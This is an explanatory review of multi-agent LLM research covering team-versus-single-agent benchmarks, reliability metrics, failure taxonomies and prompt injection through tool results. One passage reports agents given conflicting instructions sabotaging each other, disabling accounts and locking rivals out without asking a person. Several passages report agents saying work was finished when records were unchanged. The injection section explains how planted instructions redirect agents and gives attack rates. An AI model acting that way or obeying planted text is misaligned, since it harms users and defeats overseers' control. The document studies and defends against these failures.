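The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The −0.236 term is significant in the simplest analysis (p = 0.004), but not after a correction for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105) or one for testing 19 terms at once (p = 0.084). Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term that passes both corrections is a different one. It measures how much higher systems score where a single agent already scores well, which doesn't help a developer decide whether to add agents. The 0.040 term could be zero or negative, so the position of the limit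 is also uncertain.

In a further check on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases. Each case compared a single agent with the best of four teams on only 20 tasks, and five of the 15 correct predictions depended on the result of a single task. Picking the best of four noisy scores also makes apparent gains more likely.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, identify a further problem with comparing a gain to the score it started from. An agent that was unlucky on its 20 tasks has a low score, and a team then seems to improve on it. An agent that was lucky seems to lose from teamwork. If the true gain is the same for every model, the measured gain will still fall as the single agent's score rises, with a slope of

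−(1 − λ)

where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. With λ = 0.8, the slope is −0.2 even though ability has no effect on the gain.

The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the limit as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. That seems right for tasks like those in the study.

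### Predictions, tools and errors

The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in configurations it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains about 36% (R² = 0.360), so the measures of coordination add very little. Kim and colleagues compared four versions, and the full equation scored worst on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra terms.

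They report that the equation correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For all three, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best on BrowseComp-Plus.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams are at a disadvantage on tasks with many tools. They attribute this to coordination, which leaves agents sharing a fixed budget with too little for complicated tool use. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Decentralized teams did better than a single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, the most of any benchmark in the study, while centralized teams did 19% worse on Terminal-Bench, which has only two.

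The statistical term behind the tool penalty is also difficult to interpret. It multiplies the number of tools by efficiency (success divided by relative turn count), and its coefficient is negative. Single agents are the most efficient systems, so by itself this term lowers their predicted score more than a team's as tools are added, which is the opposite of a penalty on teams. The term also loses significance after the correction for having six benchmarks (p = 0.205).

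Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures create, not counts of wrong answers.

For wrong answers, they define a task-level ratio:

error ratio = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Across the experiment, this ratio is roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The overall failure rates show how much the two measures differ. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Since single agents failed more than half the tasks, no team could have failed even twice as many.

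### Why messages can't add to a full context

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team send each other. They assume the team produces its messages from the same context, so M = g(C), where g may be random.

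Mutual information, written I(Y; C), measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The information that C and M together carry about Y can be split in two ways:

I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The term I(Y; M | C) is what M adds for someone who already knows C. It is zero, because M was made from C. The last term can't be negative, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

This is the data-processing inequality. Suppose one agent works out where a film director was born and passes on only the name of the town. If two towns share that name, the next agent can't tell which one is meant, while a single agent would still have the detail that distinguishes them.

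The inequality also limits accuracy. An agent with the full context could write the team's messages itself and then answer exactly as the team would. The lowest possible error rate given C is therefore no higher than the lowest given M.

But the result applies to an ideal reader that uses everything in its context. Real models miss things, and they often do better with more computation on the same text. Discussion is one way to provide that computation. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, the inequality therefore doesn't show whether debate or a vote among separate answers works better when both use the same number of tokens.

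### Results at equal reasoning budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the idea with Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require combining several facts. Each team had the same limit on thinking tokens as the single agent and had to divide them among its members. Prompts and final answers didn't count towards the limit.

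They tried five kinds of team, and the table gives average accuracy for three. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. In the roles team, two agents try to answer while a third extracts facts and a fourth looks for mistakes.

| Thinking-token limit | One agent (%) | Sequential (%) | Debate (%) | Roles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
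| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Teams clearly did better when the limit was 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models produced no useful reasoning under so small a limit. A team may also have had more tokens to work with, because it calls the model several times and its members' answers fall at least partly outside the limit. Most of the sequential team's lead came from the two Gemini models, whose thinking tokens Tran and Kiela could count only approximately.

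The single agent had the highest average accuracy at every limit of 500 tokens or more. It led the sequential team by around 3 to 4 points at the larger limits, but debate and roles came within about a point of it at 5,000 tokens and above.

Debate beat the standard single agent in one setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. Gemini agents often stopped thinking long before the limit, so Tran and Kiela also tried prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering. That removed much of debate's lead, and all of it at 2,000 tokens.

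On MuSiQue, with the same limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 on average when it worked alone and about twice as many in the sequential team. The single agent still did better. It correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed and sometimes led the team away from the question.

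Tran and Kiela also tested whether teams cope better when the context is damaged. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the sequential team overtook the single agent, but it didn't when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences. Both systems received the same damaged text, so the team had no extra information. Working in separate steps may have helped the model ignore the noise.

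### When agents gather different evidence

None of these tests involved external tools, and Tran and Kiela say their study does not cover any advantage teams have with tools. This omission matters because tools can break the assumption that M = g(C).

Suppose one agent reads a company's filings, E₁, and another reads news reports, E₂. Their messages depend on both, so the data-processing inequality now gives

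I(Y; E₁, E₂) ≥ I(Y; M)

This guarantees that a single agent with both sets of documents could do at least as well as the team, but the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that read only the filings. In that case, whether the team has an advantage depends on whether one agent with the same budget would also have found the news reports and kept both sets in its context. It probably could for a handful of pages, but in a search through millions of tokens it may miss a lead or lose a detail when the scaffold shortens its context.

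Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the condition for messages to add information. If every agent has the shared material X₀ and agent i also has private evidence Xᵢ, then discussion can add information only if

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X₀) > 0

Private evidence can help a team only if it adds information about the answer that the shared material lacks. Even then, the agents have to mention the right facts and understand what they mean together. In one *PACE* experiment, each agent saw only part of the evidence for a four-option question. Debate scored higher than a vote with a smaller budget, but lower than random guessing.

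Teams have done better on web search. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, teams of ten Claude agents beat a single agent on BrowseComp by 3 to 4 points under the same 10-million-token limit, though the teams may have used more tokens. In Kim and colleagues' tests of newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in a decentralized team. With a lead agent, Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 34% to 48% and GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%. These results likely overstate the benefit of a team at an equal budget, because they use the best of four teams on about 100 questions and the teams probably took more turns.

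### Agents that talk to customers

All of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks let the agent work without interruption. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service, where an agent learns what it needs during a conversation. They used τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The telecoms customer also has tools and can, for example, change phone settings while the agent gives advice. The benchmark mainly scores the final state of the company's database or the customer's device.

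The single agent talked to the customer and used the tools itself. The team had three agents built from the same model:

1. A lead agent planned the work and talked to the customer.
2. A database agent made all the tool calls.
3. A policy advisor answered the lead agent's questions about what the company's rules allowed.

The budget counted every token the agents wrote, including hidden reasoning and messages to one another. It left out the text they read. In a pilot, the single agent had read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have charged the team for repeating its prompts. Yang and Shi first ran the single agent without a limit. They then gave the team

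B = 4 × Q₀.₇₅

tokens per conversation, where Q₀.₇₅ is the amount that three quarters of the single agent's conversations stayed within. This was generous to the team, which typically wrote about three to six times as many tokens as the single agent.

The team still did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed Yang and Shi's basic checks, and it tied in the other. Over the 12 combinations in their main analysis, it lost by an average of 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so a team should have helped according to Kim and colleagues' rule, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

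About a third of the team's conversations ran out of tokens, and these accounted for 74% of the average loss. The team also failed to make a change that the customer needed in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the single agent. Changes that the agent should not have made, which a policy advisor might be expected to prevent, fell only from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance.

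The team's design has a serious flaw. Only the database agent could see the tools' definitions, so the lead agent sometimes ordered it to use a tool that didn't exist or gave an argument the wrong name. Of the lead agent's orders to change something, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written, although Yang and Shi's plan had required 90%. Showing the lead agent the definitions raised this to 72% in a very small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with the correction.

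A single agent served as a useful control in three combinations. It went through a similar cycle of planning and review in one context, with the same token limit as the team. The table also shows the team's score without a token limit.

| Company and model | One agent (%) | One agent with planning (%) | Team (%) | Team, no limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 34.7 |
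| Telecoms, GPT-5-nano | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 | 22.7 |
| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 44.0 |

In both telecoms rows, the agent that planned within one context beat the team, so planning itself was not the main problem. The loss came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool definitions from the lead agent. This control can't separate the two because the single agent saw the definitions. Without a limit, the team with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched the ordinary single agent but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens.

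The choice of simulated customer may also matter. The main experiment used GPT-5.2. When GPT-4.1 played the airline's customer instead, the team with GPT-5-nano beat the single agent by 10 points. This was the team's only clear gain under any condition, and it may be a chance result among many comparisons. With the same simulated customer, the team lost by 19 and 29 points in the two airline tests with Gemini models.

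## How often do tool-using agents fail, and why?

In two large benchmarks from 2026, even the best-scoring agents failed at least a third of their attempts. In office and customer-service work, they usually failed because they did not recover after a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing. Teams of agents can also fail when members don't share useful facts or undo one another's work.

These failure rates are averages, so they don't show whether an agent can do the same job correctly every time, which a company also needs to know before leaving an agent unattended.

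### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. The pass@k measure, which Lin and Xu used to test Python, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The pass^k measure is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row is

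0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Now suppose another agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^20 is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.51

The agent with the uneven record is easier to use safely, because a developer can find out which tasks it always gets right and have a person check only the others. The agent that is 90% reliable on every task could fail on any of them, so a person would have to check them all.

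A high pass@k is useful when software can easily identify a successful attempt, as Lean does for proofs, but much less useful for refunds, where an agent normally gets one attempt and a mistake affects a real customer.

### τ-bench and the first reliability scores

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. The agents worked for a simulated shop (115 tasks) or airline (50 tasks), with tools for reading and changing records and a written policy to follow. A language model played the customer, so the wording varied between attempts, but each task had only one correct final database state. To succeed, the agent had to reach that state and give the customer any information the task required.

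To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues ran each task n times and counted the successes, c. Their estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

(c choose k) / (n choose k)

If an agent succeeds on three of four attempts, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%.

GPT-4o did best, succeeding on 61.2% of attempts in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

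Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent gave a tool the wrong argument or the customer the wrong information. In 25%, it made the wrong decision, often by misunderstanding a rule. For instance, the shop allowed only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged one item and then couldn't exchange the other. In the remaining 19%, it completed only part of a longer request.

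The agent may not have been using the shop's policy much. Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4.4 points in the shop, where common sense is often enough. At the airline, which has more arbitrary rules about things like baggage, the score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

### ThinkingBox and the records an agent leaves behind

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of a failure that is easy to miss. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room, and the agent replies that it has added the request. But the request field in the booking is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

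For *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues built 507 tasks of this kind for five fictional organisations: a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Every attempt starts from the same records. A simulated user supplies missing details only when the agent asks for them. At the end, software compares the records with the expected result. The agent can take any route to that result, but it fails if it has left out a change or made an extra one.

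Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Average success (%) | Tasks passed at least once (%) | Tasks passed all 20 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 88.6 | 20.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |
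| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 89.3 | 7.5 |

The last column comes from Li and colleagues' counts of tasks passed 20 times out of 20. Their own pass^20 figures are higher for most models because they include partial credit for tasks that a model passed 18 or 19 times.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. It also had 106 tasks that it never passed, which account for about 62% of its failed attempts, compared with only about 26% for the tasks GPT-5.4 never passed. Retrying therefore helps GPT-5.4 more, provided there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Testing in advance is more useful with Opus 5, because it tends to fail the same tasks each time. Most of the 106 tasks are solvable, since Kimi K3 failed only 31 of all 507 tasks on every attempt.

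An average over the five organisations can also hide a weakness in one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of attempts at the shop but only 8.3% at the insurer.

Failed attempts often looked finished. In 81% of the 79,853 failures that Li and colleagues examined, from 12 models, the agent had changed at least one record and then ended the conversation normally. In 43% of the failures, the records contained a change that the task didn't call for. A company that only checked whether its agent had used the right kind of tool and ended the conversation normally would miss most of these failures.

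The benchmark is easier than real work in some ways. Its simulated users are cooperative and never change their minds, and 477 of the tasks are scored without checking what the agent told the user. But the simulated users sometimes made things up, which could cause failures that weren't the agent's fault. Two language models flagged 6.3% of the users' follow-up messages as unsupported by the task. The true rate is probably lower, because human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flagged messages they checked.

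### ShellBench and correct work that breaks a safety rule

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 100 personal tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or arranging an appointment. They based the tasks on more than 10 million real requests and gave the agent realistic files, including outdated notices and phishing emails. They ran the models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each setup. One model didn't run in one scaffold, which left 53,100 attempts.

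On average, agents passed 44.4% of single attempts. They passed at least once in three tries 61.2% of the time, and on all three tries 28.2% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the best model, the figures were 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%. The scaffold made little difference on average, with mean single-attempt pass rates between 42.9% and 45.2%. The models' mean rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%.

An agent had to meet every criterion to pass, so some failures were minor. In one task, the agent had to find a restaurant that all the guests could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that supported its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152. In 331 attempts, its only mistake was leaving out a required source.

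Koc and colleagues scored safety separately from correctness. In a task about a clinic appointment, for example, the agent was allowed to use a private calendar entry to choose a time but not to mention the entry in its reply. Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of attempts.

| Model | Attempts passed (%) | Attempts with a safety failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 9.4 |
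| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 24.4 |

The three best models had the fewest safety failures. Gemini 4 Carbon passed almost as many attempts as they did but had about twice as many safety failures as either OpenAI model in the table. Part of that gap probably comes from unfinished work, since Gemini's gap with GPT-6 Astra shrank from 11.1 points to 6.8 among attempts in which the agent left files.

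About 10% of the fully correct attempts (2,589 of 26,151) failed at least one safety criterion. A test that scored only correctness would have counted them as successes.

The 15.7% figure is not a rate of actual harm, however. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that several of the most-failed criteria partly measure completeness. For example, one criterion required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup failed it. Other criteria are closer to what people usually mean by safety. In a freight task, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

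The grading is also imperfect. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models, graded 90 of the tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes on safety criteria but only 10 of 17 failures. The sample is small, but it suggests the true rate of safety failures may be lower than 15.7%.

### A taxonomy of team failures

Teams of agents often gained little over single agents on popular benchmarks. To learn why, Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to the paper's NeurIPS abstract, they built their list of failure types from a close reading of 150 traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did. Their full dataset has 1,642 traces, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and a language model labelled the failures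 in it.

The taxonomy has 14 failure types in three groups. The examples below use the names listed in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the taxonomy to other agents.

- **System design:** an agent ignores the instructions for its task or acts outside its role.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts away from the task, withholds information or ignores what another agent told it.
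- **Task verification:** the team stops too early, or a checker approves a wrong result.

According to online notes on the second version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 42% of the failures belong to the first group and 37% come from misalignment between agents, which leaves about 21% for verification. These shares may have changed as the dataset grew. The notes also give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.88 for agreement between annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so people could apply the categories consistently. The seven frameworks included AG2 and Magentic-One.

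Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix the failures by defining the agents' roles more clearly and changing how they worked together. These changes were not enough by themselves, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The researchers also did not expect better models to solve everything. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that even an organisation of capable people can fail badly if its structure is flawed.

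The shares show where teams fail, but not how many of those failures come from teamwork. A single agent can also ignore its instructions, stop too early or approve its own wrong answer. To find out, the researchers would need to label single-agent attempts at the same tasks. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence on this question because they ran single agents and teams on the same tasks.

### Teams that have to talk to each other

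Some tasks require agents to cooperate. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge weapons from the bars. The agents have different skills and starting places, can't see what the others see, and coordinate only by chat.

Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 52.0% of the 100 main tasks, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 45.0% and GPT-5 Mini with 36.0%. These are small models, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

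The researchers also varied how Gemini's agents worked together.

| Setup | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6 |
| Team without chat | 22.9 |
| Team without chat, given a shared plan | 17.6 |
| Team with chat | 52.0 |
| Team with one coordinator who sees every message | 60.0 |

Chat more than doubled the team's success, but a plan written by people didn't help agents that couldn't talk. Shu and colleagues suggest that without chat the agents couldn't repair the plan when something went wrong. Apart from the 52.0%, the percentages seem to come from a subset of about 35 tasks, so small differences between the setups could be due to chance. The single agent may also have been at a disadvantage because each agent takes one action per round, so a team of ten can take ten times as many actions before the rounds run out.

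More messages did not mean better results. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task, while Gemini sent 11. Shu and colleagues classified the communication errors in Gemini's messages and found that 38% were out of date or redundant, such as asking for sticks after a teammate had already made the staff that needed them. Another 16% confused one agent's role with another's.

Shu and colleagues also report that fewer than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success. This figure counts every action in a failed task as wasted. In the tasks that Gemini's teams completed, about 61% of actions contributed.

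### Agents with conflicting instructions

Agents that work for different people may not share a goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program on a shared machine. Each had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours per run.

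All the models soon treated the other agents' actions as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. The instructions made a conflict unavoidable, but the agents could have stopped and asked a person which language to use.

Newer models were much better at ending the conflict peacefully. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. But in some runs with Mythos models, the truce came only after one agent had locked out the others and then restored their access. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict with a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers dropped their instructions, though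 no person had agreed to this.

Agents can also harm one another without hostility. Copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they may all try to use the same resource at once. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

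Paliskara and colleagues found a related problem in *Worse Together* (November 2026), which simulated four settings with shared resources. Users as a group did worse when each had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. One possible reason is that a single agent can weigh all the users' needs, while an agent with only one user has less reason to limit its use of the shared resources.

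### Which failures have stronger models reduced?

Newer models are less likely to leave work unfinished or change the wrong record. The following figures are shares of all attempts, calculated by multiplying each model's failure rate on ThinkingBox by the proportion of its failures that Li and colleagues assigned to each type.

| Main problem | Claude Opus 4.6 (% of attempts) | Claude Opus 5 (% of attempts) |
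|---|---|---|
| Did not recover from a tool error or failed lookup | 53.0 | 32.3 |
| Made a wrong change to the records | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Left the user's request incomplete | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Never tried to make the required change | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Almost all of Opus 5's remaining failures are in the first row. The labelling rule somewhat inflates that share, because an attempt with several problems is counted only under the first one that applies, and tool errors are checked first. For example, an agent that ignored an error and then changed the wrong record appears in the first row. A developer could still reduce the risk by having the scaffold check the records after each change, before the agent tells the user that the work is done.

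Coordination has improved less evenly. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based game in 12 hours, and the games were poor with every model. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed nearly a thousand changes to the shared code but merged only a small fraction of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and merged most of their changes.

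Teams still struggle to use facts that only one member has. In another Anthropic experiment, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. For a decision like this, giving one agent all the evidence is safer than relying on a discussion to bring it out.

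## How can hostile content reach an agent through its tools?

An attacker can also cause failures by placing instructions where an agent will read them, such as in a web page, an email, a file or a tool's description. Recent models resist most of these prompt injections, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. In a September 2026 stress test of coding agents, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 57% of attempts without screening and 13% with it.

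### Why a model may obey its data

The scaffold puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls into the same context. Labels show where each part came from, but the model processes everything as one sequence of tokens. A database can receive a command and a customer's name separately, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model has no such separation and has to infer from the wording and the labels which sentences to follow.

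Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and the sender of one email has written that any AI reading it should answer in rhyme. If the agent writes the summary in rhyme, it has followed the sender instead of its user.

Hostile content can do real harm only if the agent reads text that an outsider can write, has access to something valuable, and can act or send data out. An inbox assistant often meets all three conditions, since it reads strangers' emails alongside private ones and can send replies. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim because, as Anthropic points out, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises it.

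Most of the harm requires an agent to read untrusted content, have access to private data, and be able to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents it. An agent that browses the web without access to private files has little to leak, and an agent that can only show text to its user can't forward anything. But many useful jobs need all three. A sandbox helps only if it blocks the channel through which data could leave. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, a manipulated agent can still send out private data in a plausible-looking message.

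### AgentDojo's two scores

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks cover banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. As *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains, software then checks the final state of the environment and the agent's tool calls to see whether the attacker succeeded. The benchmark gives two main scores:

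utility = user tasks completed / user tasks attempted

attack success rate = attacks that reached their goal / attacks attempted

An agent that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless for email. A defence therefore has to be judged on both how often attacks succeed and how well the agent still does its tasks.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks and defences were relatively simple. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. For example, a coding agent may need to follow the setup guide of a software project it has just downloaded. A model that ignored every instruction in outside text would be safe from injection but would fail at that task.

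According to Anthropic, Claude models had reached the top of most public prompt-injection benchmarks by July 2026. But a high score on a fixed list of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers invent new ones.

### Attack rates in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 separates coding, computer use (clicking and typing on a graphical desktop) and web browsing. For coding and computer use, the security company Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker trained by attacking earlier Claude models in the same test scenarios. Gray Swan also built a stronger version for coding, with longer training and more varied attacks. The browsing attacks came from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

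Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. Both models had extended thinking on.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Fable 5.1, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
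| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Safeguards stopped most of the stronger attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 but protected only two more scenarios, so an attacker with 200 tries would still succeed in almost every scenario. Anthropic regards this test as highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt.

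Much of Fable 5.1's vulnerability to attacks in coding came from another safety measure. A classifier looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to attack. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result may understate Fable 5.1's own vulnerability, since the classifier could have redirected the most dangerous attacks. The combined rate for both models matters more to users of Fable 5.1, because they get the same fallback.

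Which of the three settings is most vulnerable also depends on who is attacking. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. At 15 attempts, they succeeded most often in computer use, at 4.1%, and only 0.3% of the time in coding, where the automated attacker had succeeded far more often.

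On the same benchmark, the most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards, but the public versions of the other models may have included some.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical environment succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, the chance without safeguards would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some scenarios must have withstood many more attempts than others.

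Even a very low success rate matters when an attack is easy to repeat. At a rate of 0.1%, a malicious email that reaches 1,000 agents would succeed about once on average.

These figures describe the models of September 2026 and earlier. Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test Anthropic reported. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and their rates could differ from each other because they have different safeguards.

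### Training the model and screening its tools

Developers can train a model on tasks that contain planted instructions and reward it for carrying on with the user's request. This needs no extra software when the agent runs, and it works on tasks that nobody can plan in advance. In Anthropic's July browsing test, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5, both without safeguards. The models differ in other ways, so training against injection may not explain the whole difference. Training also can't guarantee that a model will recognise an attack unlike any it has seen.

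Classifiers add a check outside the model. Anthropic's injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Some other systems rewrite or remove the suspicious text. Anthropic also offers auto mode in its coding and browser products, which combines the probes with a second classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it runs.

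Two layers are much better than one only if they fail on different attacks. Suppose the probes miss 20% of attacks and the second classifier misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 2% of attacks get past both layers, but that rises to 10% if every attack that fools the second classifier also fools the probes.

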